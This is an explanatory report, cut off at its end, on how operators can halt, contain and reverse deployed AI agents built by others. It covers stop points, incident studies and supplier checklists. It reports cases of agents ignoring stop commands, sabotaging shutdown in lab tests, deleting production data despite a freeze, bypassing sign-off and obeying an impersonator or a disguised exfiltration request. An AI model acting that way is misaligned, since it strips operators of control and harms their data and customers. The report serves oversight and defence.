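# Making deployed AI agents stoppable by operators who did not build them

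## Agents run by people who did not build them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools to take actions such as searching files, changing records, filling in web forms and sending messages. It combines a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, with a harness, the ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions and holds the passwords and keys those actions require. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that a language model becomes an agent only when the software around it supplies what it lacks, at minimum a memory and some tools.

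Many organizations subscribe to or install agents that someone else built. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% were at least experimenting with agents. Of the 30 widely used agents in the index, 23 were fully closed source at the end of 2025, so a business running one of them could not have read its code.

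Here the *developer* is the company or project that built the agent or the product containing it, and the *operator* is the business or person who runs it without having built it. *Providers* run what an agent depends on, such as the model, the cloud servers, or a mail or database service. One company can be both developer and provider. Legal texts divide the roles differently. In the EU AI Act, a "provider" supplies an AI system and a "deployer" uses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that for high-risk systems the Act requires the provider to build in a means of interruption and the deployer to organize human oversight, largely by following the provider's instructions. Singapore's framework for agents now separates platform providers from system providers and app developers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* (2026).

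### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small wholesaler has a customer database full of duplicates and firms that closed years ago. The office manager asks an agent to merge the duplicates and delete customers the business no longer trades with.

The harness first assembles a long text for the model, containing the manager's request, the developer's standing instructions, and a description of each available tool, such as one for searching a database, editing or deleting a record, or sending an email. It sends this text to the model, which usually runs on a provider's servers. The model returns a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as the delete tool and record 4471. Record 4471 is still unchanged at this point, because the model "never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who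 build on the company's Claude models.

Next the harness checks the request against its permission rules, which either allow the action automatically, hold it for a person's approval, or block it. If the rules allow the deletion, the harness attaches a credential (a password, key or token that lets the agent use an account) and sends the command to the database service. The service checks the credential and deletes the record, but it cannot check whether the customer had really stopped trading. The deletion may also remove the customer from a mailing list or cancel a standing order. All of these changes are side effects, meaning changes the agent makes outside its own memory.

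The service then reports to the harness, which adds the report to the text and sends all of it back to the model, and the model produces the next request. The loop ends when the model returns something other than a tool request, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or repetitions. It can repeat hundreds of times in an afternoon without anyone typing anything, and a person doesn't have to start it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists "triggers" among the parts of an agent's design. These are conditions, such as the arrival of an email, that cause the agent to act. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task.

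Operators can stop an agent between the model's request and its execution. As Perez observes, the program that holds the accounts is conventional software, and conventional measures will stop it. Revoking a credential or severing a connection works whatever text the model produces. Several proposals for business agents also separate request from execution. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), the model only proposes actions, and a control environment outside it authorizes and executes them. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, would also place the credentials and the authoritative record of events with a "host" that answers to the organization, so that a business can replace its agent without losing track of what the old one did. This design has not yet been implemented.

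If the harness has sent a command and is still waiting for a reply, shutting down the agent does not cancel the command. Majid distinguishes commands that were never sent, those that succeeded, those that failed, and those whose result is unknown. A timeout does not show that a command failed, since the database may have deleted the record and the reply may have been lost. An operator who stops an agent mid-task should therefore expect to find one or two actions whose outcome is unknown.

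### Who controls which part

The arrangement determines how much of this loop the operator can access. The table describes the usual case, but individual products differ.

| Part | Hosted business product | Agent on the operator's computer | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, or a model provider it selects | Model provider | Developer or model provider |
| Harness | Developer, on its own or rented servers | Developer writes it; operator's machine runs it | Developer writes it; it runs in the operator's browser or on a hosted machine |
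| Credentials | Developer's platform holds them; operator sets roles and permissions | Operator's own files, keys and accounts | Operator's logged-in sessions |
| Data the agent changes | Developer's platform stores it | Operator, or a database provider | Owner of each website |
| Record of actions | Whatever the platform displays | Files on the machine, plus the services' own logs | Browser history, plus the websites' own records |

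HubSpot's Breeze, an agent builder inside a customer-database product, is an example of the hosted kind. The operator fills in templates, picks the triggers and sets which actions need approval, while HubSpot's platform chooses the model. Approval is the default, but agents that start on a trigger can run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product of the platform and the business, in which neither side fully sees or controls what the other has contributed. They found no documented way to stop a running Breeze agent. On some other business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The one advantage for the operator is that Breeze mostly acts on internal databases and company tools, which limits the damage it can do outside the product.

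When an agent runs on the operator's own computer, the operator can switch off the machine running the harness, but some of the agent's work may happen elsewhere. In Anthropic's system, file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run on the machine of whoever runs the application, while web searches and certain code run on Anthropic's servers. The agent can also reach much of the operator's machine unless someone has restricted its access. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes an incident in which Google's Antigravity agent was asked to clear one project's cache and deleted an entire drive partition. The owner could switch off the computer, but that did not prevent the deletion. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed.

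A browser agent such as Perplexity's Comet clicks, types and moves between web pages. If the wholesaler's database has a web interface, a browser agent can tidy it by pressing the same buttons the office manager would, typically in the manager's own logged-in session. The agent may then have no separate credential to revoke, in which case cutting off its access means logging out the manager too. The website's owner may have no dealings with the agent's developer and may not know that an agent is using the site. Staufer and colleagues report that Comet's users could not easily intervene between sending a request and the end of the task. Some other agents run their browser remotely, such as ChatGPT Agent, which uses a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so closing the laptop does not necessarily stop the agent.

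Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Typically, the deployer owns only the tool interfaces outright. The program's server belongs to either the deployer or a cloud company, and model providers, chip makers, regulators, utilities and data centers control the other four. A firm that runs the agent on its own machine can at least unplug that machine. A firm using a hosted product may control only the tool permissions, which are unreliable because an agent that loses one tool may retry or find another way to get the same result.

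### Halting, containing and reversing

People use "stop the agent" to mean three different things. *Halting* prevents the agent from taking further actions. *Containing* limits what it can reach or change, whether or not it is still running. *Reversing* repairs what it has already done, either by rollback, which returns data to a saved earlier state, or by compensation, which uses a new action, such as a refund, to offset one that can't be undone.

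Suppose the wholesaler's agent treats any customer who has not ordered in twelve months as gone and deletes their record. Some seasonal buyers order only about every fourteen months. The agent starts at two o'clock, and by the time the office manager notices at twenty past, it has deleted the records of 300 active customers.

If the manager only halts the agent, the 300 customers stay deleted and the agent's credential still works. If the agent has a nightly trigger, it will start again at midnight with the same rule.

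Containing the agent could mean revoking its access to the database, which stops the deletions. But the agent is still running and still has access to the mail account, so if its task included sending a farewell note to former customers, it will still send them.

In the third and least obvious case, the firm's IT contractor restores last night's backup at half past two while the agent is still working. The 300 customers reappear, still with no orders in twelve months, and the agent deletes them again. Nothing has malfunctioned, since the agent is applying the same instruction to the same data. The restored copy also lacks every order that staff entered that morning.

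The repair has to wait until nothing is writing to the database, so halting and containing are more urgent. But either can do harm if badly timed. A merge copies details into the record that will survive and then deletes the other, so a halt between the two steps leaves a customer's records half merged. In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a halted system can be left without causing further harm. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt in a safe state but, as Perez notes, does not define the term. For the wholesaler, a reasonable definition would be that no record is half merged, no command is pending, and staff can keep taking orders.

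Much of this depends on how somebody sets the agent up. Wang and colleagues conclude from their incidents that what a person can "know, see, stop, and undo" depends critically on how much the agent does between points of human involvement, as well as on the model. Operators often make part of that choice themselves, for example by requiring approval for deletions or having the agent pause after fifty records.

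### What the developer would have known

When a company's own software goes wrong, its programmers have the source code, which shows where the program runs, what starts it and whether it retries after a failure. They also have detailed logs, and they know the side effects, for instance that deleting a customer also cancels the standing order.

Operators of other complicated machines lack some of this too. Perez compares agent operators with airlines, which do not build their aircraft but have their own maintenance organizations, engineering departments and flight-data monitoring, and can press the manufacturer with some independence. A business that runs an AI agent cannot inspect the model and relies on the provider's account of it, and a small wholesaler has no engineering department.

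Operators who did not build an agent need substitutes for its source code, its developer's logs and knowledge of its side effects. In place of source code, they can keep a written inventory of every trigger that starts the agent, every account it can use and every switch that affects it. In place of the developer's logs, they can use records that the agent does not write, such as the database's change history and the mail server's copy of sent messages. Majid's design likewise does not rely on an agent's own explanation of what it did. These records help only if they show which actions were the agent's and which were the staff's. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes an attacker who misuses a purchasing agent's privileges and leaves audit logs that look legitimate, because every action carries a trusted identity. Giving the agent its own account at least makes it easier to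 trace. The practical way to learn about side effects is to try the agent on a copy of the data while somebody watches what else changes.

Staufer and colleagues found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit, for 12 of the 30 agents in their index. Operators also cannot use an inventory to predict what the model will output next. The Australian guidance, from six agencies, advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Giving an agent write access to a database of live customers arguably already goes beyond that advice.

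### When a control counts as usable

*AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading the maturity of agents, has an emergency-stop criterion that a person can quickly halt the agent and that halting it ends the ongoing work. Operators who did not build the agent need a stricter test. A control is usable if a named person who is not a developer can use it to halt the agent, contain it or reverse its actions, under time pressure and without the agent's cooperation. A product can pass this test for one of these tasks and fail it for another.

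The person responsible for a control needs to be named, because if it belongs to "the IT side", the person actually responsible may be a contractor on holiday. In one of Perez's scenarios, a connected oven overheats under an agent's control while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. Offices have the same problem when the employee who sees the damage lacks the administrator's password.

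Operators face different time pressure when halting an agent than when reversing its actions. For halting, a fair model is ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, which calls for a stop that a single human action triggers and that overrides all other functions. Reversal, such as restoring a database, takes more than one action, and it is enough that the operator can follow written steps correctly under stress.

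Operators most easily overlook the condition that a stop must work without the agent's cooperation, because the obvious way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. A typed instruction only gives the model more text, and the harness keeps executing whatever requests the model returns. Wang and colleagues record an agent built on the OpenClaw software that began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. In 2025 experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Those tests were artificial, and the rate was nearer 16% in a benchmark of more realistic scenarios. Agents can also obey the wrong person, as when one shut itself down and deleted its files at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to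 match the owner's. A chat message may well work and is easy to try, but it does not meet the standard.

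## What incident records show about attempts to stop AI

Two studies from 2026 examine incidents in which AI systems went wrong and people tried, or could have tried, to stop them. Both use the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near harms that the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Perez used only this database, while Wang and colleagues also used a similar one, the AIAAIC repository. Some of the same incidents probably appear in both studies, so their results are not independent.

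### How people lose control of an agent

Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records by product name, by the catalogs' own "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the title, then read the news reports behind each match. They found 695 incidents between 2016 and 2026 in which a deployed agent failed someone who used or encountered it. When they checked 280 of the records the search had passed over, they found 23 more that belonged in the study.

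Their definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants, so they divided the incidents by autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each step the system contributed. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent took the lead, and the person only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched the results. A wholesaler's agent that tidies a customer database by itself would count as high-autonomy.

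The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, four of which concern stopping an agent or undoing its work.

| Kind of failure | Meaning | All incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop the action before it takes effect | 60 | 54 |
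| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent, override it or pass the task to a person, and this does not restore human control | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo the action, correct the outcome or get a meaningful remedy | 42 | 20 |

One incident can fall under several kinds of failure, so the rows overlap. As a check, two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents. They agreed closely on these four kinds of failure, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

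Insufficient control includes both missing controls and controls that failed. Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's Weather app from generic prompts, and the company disabled the whole feature because it had no narrower control. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite an explicit freeze on changes.

Almost all failures that left no time to intervene involved highly autonomous agents. At a financial services firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request disguised as routine administration. The agent did not pause for approval, and the export appeared in the log only after the data had left, so a stop button would not have helped. It also would not have helped at the software company PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds.

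An agent may be unable to undo even minor damage. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member, who had no connection to the agent or its user, from a waitlist. It then reported that it could not restore the person's place.

Among the high-autonomy incidents, cases where it was too late to intervene outnumber failed interventions by about three to one. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of such differences, because the counts reflect which failures became public. The ratio therefore does not establish that operators should worry more about fast agents than about disobedient ones.

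### Regaining control from outside the conversation

Wang and colleagues report that when people regained control, they generally did so from outside the channel they used to instruct the agent. A German man's Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and neighbors called the police, who entered the apartment and unplugged it. When an OpenClaw agent was emptying a user's Gmail inbox, she had to get to her computer and end the process there.

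Engineers call a stop out-of-band when it acts through a channel the agent neither reads nor controls. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the weakness of typed instructions, which an agent may weigh against one another.

Controls outside the conversation can fail too. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the two-person sign-off that production changes normally needed. It deleted and recreated an environment, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

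The finding about outside control is plausible but weakly supported. Wang and colleagues cite three cases and do not count how often people regained control or how they did it. The original report of the third case, a dispatch bot at an Australian telecommunications company, describes something different.

### The Australian dispatch bot

Wang and colleagues describe a bot that repeatedly sent out field technicians in error and continued while staff tried to stop it. Their source is *Incident 194* in the AI Incident Database, whose summary describes the bot as "allegedly unable to be stopped by the automation team." The entry names neither the company nor the developer. Its only report is a copy of *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020), a Medium post by someone who claims to have seen the events "up close and personal."

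According to the post, the company put the bot in charge of every incident on its network in early 2018, expecting to cut its operating costs by more than a quarter. The bot ran a series of checks on each incident, then tried to fix the problem remotely. If that failed, it assumed a technician had to visit the customer and issued a work order. If neither was clearly right, it passed the case to a human operator.

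Within a few weeks, the company noticed that the bot was sending out far too many technicians. Visits were expensive, and staff had always treated them as the last resort. The team later found that some incidents made sense only to a person who could combine several clues, and that a person would have decided differently in those cases.

The team could not turn the bot off because the company had already let go the people needed to replace it, not because the bot ignored a command. The company had installed the bot between the customers and the human operators, with no way to send only some incidents through it. Turning it off would have left people to handle every incident. The company therefore left it running and started a second project to repair it while it was in use. The repair took more than a year, and the company allegedly wasted about $11 million in operating costs.

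The company could have halted the bot, but then nobody would have dealt with the incidents, so the system had no safe state. Nobody regained control through an outside channel either, although the case's place in Wang and colleagues' argument suggests that someone did. A narrower control might have been enough. The bot could already hand cases to a person, and handing over only its dispatch orders would have needed fewer staff than taking back every incident.

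This is one person's recollection, published about two years later, and its timeline is inconsistent. The company notices the problem within weeks, yet the author later writes that detecting the failure took considerably longer than fixing it. The author does give a specific reason why nobody turned the bot off, and it is more ordinary than a machine refusing to stop.

### What stopped other AI systems

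Perez set aside 80 incidents from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database to develop the method, and studied the other 1,400. In 187 of these, AI was only incidental to the harm. For the remaining 1,213, Perez recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. Private organizations made 76 of the 241 stops, as when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its first racist posts. Government agencies made 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. The other 32 were technical cutoffs inside the system that worked in real time. The private category does not separate developers from businesses using someone else's product, so the figures don't show how often operators stopped systems they had not built.

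Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. This rule is hard to apply. Perez recorded no stop when a shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one hitting a child, but counted Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

Perez used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to code the incidents because paying people to code so many would have exceeded any realistic budget. For each incident, both models read the database's summary and up to eight reports, then answered the same questions under fixed rules and gave reasons, without seeing each other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance and personally decided contested cases that involved agentic systems or physical harm.

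The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. The kappa scores were 0.46 and 0.32, much lower than those of Wang and colleagues' human coders, who answered different questions. Part of the gap arises because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is high when four in five incidents belong to one category.

Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed the coding in five. But the main result seems more reliable than this suggests, because 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, with no later correction, had no stop.

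### Agentic systems in the same data

Perez classed a system as agentic if it pursued an objective over several steps and acted on the world with limited supervision. This covers self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as software. Of the 120 incidents involving agentic systems, the system was stopped in 38 (32%), compared with 18% for non-agentic tools. Perez leaves open whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. The labels for autonomy were among the least reliable in the study.

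Perez judged that a stop had been possible in 632 of the incidents that lacked one. In 506 of these, the missing element was legal or institutional. The means to stop the system existed, but nobody had the authority to require its use. For agentic systems, however, a technical element was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

The legal majority depends heavily on one coding rule, which treats deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. The weakness of the agentic result is that few of the systems resemble a business's AI agent. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots, only six software agents, and one another kind of system. In a fatal 2016 crash, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer, and the missing technology was a detector that could tell the trailer from a bright sky. A business whose agent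 is deleting customer records more likely lacks a way to end a running task.

In Perez's totals, nothing stopped the system in 82 agentic incidents. Of these, 35 lacked a legal or technical element, which leaves 47 in which a stop was available but nobody used it. That is 57%, compared with 35% of all incidents in which nothing stopped the system. The exact share is uncertain because the two models disagreed most about whether a stop was absent or unused. The dispatch bot arguably belongs among the incidents with an unused stop.

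Perez found only two incidents out of 1,213 in which a system resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first corrections. Neither resembles the laboratory tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### Why neither study gives a failure rate

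These studies do not show that attempts to stop an agent fail 80% of the time, because nobody has counted the attempts. Many of the 972 incidents without a stop involved no attempt to stop the agent, and the catalogs leave out agents that ran without trouble.

Successful stops are especially likely to be missing from incident records. If the wholesaler's office manager notices three wrong deletions, halts the agent and quickly restores the records, there is no harm to report and no reason to tell a journalist. Perez makes the same point about stops that quietly avert harm. The database accepts near harms but doesn't label them consistently, so their share of the entries is unknown.

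Selective reporting can greatly distort the failure rate. Suppose businesses try to stop agents 1,000 times and fail 50 times. If 30 of the failures become public but only five of the successes do, a catalog will show 30 failures in 35 attempts, or 86%, when the true rate is 5%. A catalog can also understate the rate, because companies keep some failures to themselves and never notice others. Wang and colleagues add that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, which makes them a poor sample of agents doing office work.

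The age of the incidents is also a problem. Half of those in Perez's database date from 2024 or earlier. In Wang and colleagues' data, the high-autonomy incidents come mostly from later years, so comparing low and high autonomy partly means comparing older and newer products.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents from 2022 through 2026. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI took an action, and 81 of those events (24%) led to actual harm. Because this is a share of disclosed events, it does not measure how likely a particular agent is to cause harm or how likely it is that someone will be able to stop it.

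Wang and colleagues note that neither of their two catalogs records how many actions an agent took after the last human input, whether it had to ask for approval at any point, or whether anyone could undo the result. An operator can record all of this for its own agents. If it also logs every attempt to stop them, including those that worked, it can calculate how often its controls fail.

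## Checking the stop options and assigning authority before deployment

Most of what an operator needs to know in an emergency is easier to find out before the agent starts work. The operator can start by listing the agents, then find every point where someone could stop each one, learn who controls each point, and get the supplier's answers in writing. The supplier is whichever company sells or hosts the product, usually the developer. The operator can then decide who may stop an agent and on what evidence.

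### Listing the agents

Each agent needs its own entry in the operator's inventory of triggers, accounts and switches. The entry should also give the agent's schedule and its dependants, meaning the people, software and other agents that rely on its work. The entry for the wholesaler's agent would show that it can use the customer database and a mail account, and that it starts every midnight and whenever the office manager asks. It would also show that the mailing list and the standing orders depend on the records the agent edits.

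A business may not know about all of its agents, because some arrive as new features in products it already uses. To find them, it can check invoices for subscriptions, review the lists of connected applications that many services keep, and ask staff, who can often name the rest. Traffic logs are less reliable. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 products in their index published stable details that a website could use to recognize the agent. Another six used browser labels resembling Chrome's, so their visits looked like a person's.

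The disruption a stop causes depends largely on who or what relies on the agent. The Australian telecommunications company kept its dispatch bot running because nobody was left to do the bot's work.

Agents also depend on things the operator doesn't control. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full service returned only on July 1, as Perez recounts. A business running its agent on Fable 5 would have had it stopped by someone else's decision. The entry should name the model, if the supplier will disclose it, and who takes over the work if the model becomes unavailable.

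### Finding the stop points and who controls them

The operator can most easily start with the product's own controls, then check the accounts, the machine and the supplier. For the wholesaler, which uses a hosted product, the result might look like this.

| Stop point | Who can use it | What may continue | How to confirm it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button for the running task | Office manager | Commands already sent; the midnight run | The database's change history shows no new edits |
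| Switch for the nightly trigger | Office manager | The task already running | Nothing starts at midnight |
| Agent's database account | IT contractor | Emails from the mail account | The database refuses the agent's next command |
| Agent's mail account | IT contractor | Deletions in the database | The mail server shows no new messages |
| Suspension of the whole subscription | Supplier's support desk | Commands already sent | The supplier confirms, and both histories stay unchanged |

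No single stop option is enough, and Perez reaches the same conclusion for agents in general. For example, a program shut down on one server can restart on another, and cutting the power may corrupt the logs that would show what happened. The wholesaler would need the options in the first three rows to end the deletions and keep them from resuming, and the option in the fourth to stop the farewell emails.

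The second column should list people by name, and each of them should log in and find the control before the agent goes live. This often reveals that the button appears only for administrators, or that the only administrator has left. The operator should also try each control once, on a copy of the data, while the agent runs a long, harmless task. The operator should check the result in the database's history, because a product's screen can show "stopped" while the database is still receiving commands.

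### Documented stops in 30 products

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 products, 20 of which had documentation for a way to pause or stop the agent. Four had no such documentation even though they could run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. The other six fall into neither group. Some business platforms could only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so a firm with one faulty agent would also have to halt those that were working properly.

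According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, these figures are based only on public information. The researchers did no experimental testing, though they opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could. A documented stop button may therefore fail or end only the text on the screen, and some products may have a stop option that isn't documented. The researchers recorded "none found" when they could not find public information and "none" only when they had confirmed that something was absent.

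They also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

The index is a snapshot from December 31, 2025, and any of the four products may have gained a stop since. Someone considering one of them should search its current documentation for "stop," "cancel" and "pause," and check whether each control ends a running task or only prevents new ones. In workflow tools, the switch that turns an agent off may only prevent new tasks. Two of the four, MobileAgent and n8n, have open-source harnesses, and an operator that runs either on its own machine can at least end the program there.

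Staufer and colleagues also found that six business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, let deployed agents start on an event such as a new email and finish without human involvement. Such an agent can start when nobody is watching, so its operator especially needs to know how to end a single run.

### Questions for the supplier

Documentation rarely covers everything in the table of stop points. The remaining questions should go to the supplier in writing, before the operator signs.

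| Question | What a usable answer contains | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do we end a task that is already running? | The control, where it is, and which staff roles can see it | "Just tell the agent to stop." |
| Can we stop one agent and leave the others running? | A separate control for each agent | "You can suspend your workspace." |
| After a stop, what happens to commands already sent, retries and scheduled runs? | A separate answer for each | "The agent stops immediately." |
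| Where does the agent run, and does it continue if we close the browser or switch off our computer? | The location of the program and of any remote browser | "It runs in the cloud." |
| Which accounts does it use, and can we cut them off ourselves? | A list, with steps that need no help from the supplier | "Our platform manages access securely." |
| Who at your company can stop it for us, at what hours and how quickly? | A telephone number, its hours and a response time | "Submit a ticket." |
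| What records can we export after a stop, and how long do you keep them? | The fields, the format and a number of days | "Logs are available to our engineers." |
| What happens to a running task if the model becomes unavailable? | Whether it halts, waits or switches to another model | "We use several leading models." |
| When did you last test the stop, and on which version? | A date, a version and a result | "We are SOC 2 certified." |

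The table's answer "The agent stops immediately" is incomplete because it doesn't cover commands that the database has received but not finished. A supplier that understands its product will usually mention these commands without being asked.

Certification is a common answer because of how the industry reports on safety. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security, and seldom through tests of the agent. SOC 2, for example, is an auditing standard for how a company protects its customers' data. HubSpot holds several certifications and hired a firm to test Breeze for security holes, but published neither the method nor the results. Such a certificate is little evidence that the office manager can end a task at twenty past two.

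The contract should include the answers and a promise of notice before any of them changes. An update can remove a button from a hosted product, and a salesperson's assurance won't help the person looking for that button. The poor response to the index's researchers suggests that many companies don't readily answer such questions, but a customer has more leverage than the researchers did because it can withhold a purchase. If the supplier still won't answer, the operator can limit the agent to accounts that its own staff can cut off, or choose another product.

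### Who may stop the agent

Someone must also feel entitled to use the control. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that one of its runs had continued for hours after an alert amid confusion over whether to stop it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) put the delay at two and a half hours. A wholesaler with no written rule for stopping an agent could easily take longer.

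Giving everyone permission to stop an agent may not solve this either. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone could use, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Nobody knows exactly why the riders walked on, but the case is a reason to assign one person to stop the agent when needed, while still allowing everyone else to do so.

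A sensible arrangement for a small business is to let any employee stop the agent and to name one person who must stop it when the evidence warrants it. That person needs a deputy for holidays and illness. Restarting should require the named person's approval, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than restarting a faulty agent.

Requests from outside the firm need more care, because a caller who claims to be from the supplier and asks staff to halt an agent may be trying to disrupt the business. Perez argues that whoever carries out a stop must be able to verify who ordered it and whether that person had the authority. To check a caller's identity, staff can call the supplier back on a number the firm already has.

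An employee should be able to see the evidence without understanding the agent. The wholesaler might write down three signs: the agent deletes a customer who has ordered in the past fifteen months, it edits records it was not asked to touch, or a customer complains about a message nobody on the staff sent. Perez treats whose knowledge counts as a separate question from what evidence is sufficient. The distinction is useful here because the salesperson who recognizes a seasonal buyer's name knows something that neither the IT contractor nor the supplier does. The rule should let the salesperson act on that knowledge without first persuading either of them.

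Small firms are most likely to lack cover at night. The wholesaler's agent runs at midnight, when the office manager is asleep and the supplier's support desk may be closed. The firm could pay staff to take turns on call, giving whoever is on duty the passwords, the authority to stop the agent and a phone that receives the alerts. Moving the run to nine in the morning is much cheaper. If the agent has to work at night and nobody can watch it, the firm must rely on automatic limits and should give the agent only tasks whose results can safely go unchecked until morning.

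### A rule for deciding when to stop

Stopping an agent causes some loss, and the evidence of harm is rarely conclusive. A simple rule is for the operator to stop the agent when *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of harm, *L* is the loss that stopping would avoid, and *C* is the loss that stopping would cause.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent is deleting records faster than usual. The manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is working from a bad rule, in which case letting it run all afternoon would cost the firm $200,000 in lost orders. Stopping it would cost $4,000 in overtime and delayed work. The expected loss from letting it run is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000. That is more than $4,000, so the manager should stop the agent.

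Dividing the cost of a stop by the loss gives the break-even probability, which is $4,000 / $200,000, or 2%. The manager only needs to judge whether the chance is above 2%, not estimate it exactly. The operator can lower this threshold in advance by making stops cheaper. If having two employees do the work by hand for an afternoon cuts the cost to $1,000, a stop is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%.

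*L* is only the loss that the stop would prevent. If the agent has already done $150,000 of the damage, stopping saves at most $50,000. At a 5% probability, that is worth $2,500, so under the stopping rule, the agent should continue. But the manager may have a cheaper option, such as a fifteen-minute pause to look at ten deleted records. That might cost $200, which is well worth paying to protect an expected $2,500. The check would probably also show whether the agent's rule for deleting records is bad.

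Waiting for better evidence without pausing can also cost money. If the $200,000 loss would build up evenly over four hours, each hour of delay adds $50,000 to the possible loss and, at a 5% probability, $2,500 to the expected loss.

The rule is crude. It treats a 5% chance of losing $200,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000, but a firm that would not survive the larger loss should stop well below the break-even point. It leaves out harm to customers and strangers unless the operator includes it. It also doesn't apply where the law requires a stop whatever the cost. And few people can tell a 2% chance from a 5% one while records are disappearing, so the operator should do the calculation during planning and use it to choose the visible signs that staff will act on, such as fifty deletions in an hour.

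### Wrongful stops

An operator that follows this rule will often stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. If twenty alarms each have a 5% chance of indicating harm, on average 19 will be false. Stopping every time costs 20 × $4,000, or $80,000, and prevents one $200,000 loss. The policy saves the firm $120,000, but 19 of the 20 people who pressed the button will each appear to have wasted $4,000.

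If the firm blames an operator for stopping an agent unnecessarily, the next operator will wait until the evidence is beyond doubt, by which time most of the loss may have occurred. Even without a reprimand, the incentives favor waiting, because the disruption from an unnecessary stop is easier to see than a loss that a stop prevented.

Staff therefore need written protection before the first false alarm. The policy should state that the firm will not discipline anyone for stopping an agent in good faith when one of the agreed signs was present, or when they reasonably believed the agent was doing harm. Managers should judge the decision by what the person knew at the time. The cost of stops should go to a general budget, since a sales team that pays for them from its own budget will make fewer. After each stop, someone should record what prompted it and what it cost. If 200 alarms in a row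 turn out to be false, the sign is too sensitive and the firm should change it.

This protection should not cover every stop. An abrupt halt can leave records half merged or a customer's payment unfinished, and Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without good reason can injure riders. Where stopping is dangerous, the written rule should specify a safer action, such as letting the current record finish, and staff should know it in advance.

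### What the EU AI Act requires

For some agents, the EU AI Act also divides the work of stopping them between the provider and the deployer, who is the operator here.

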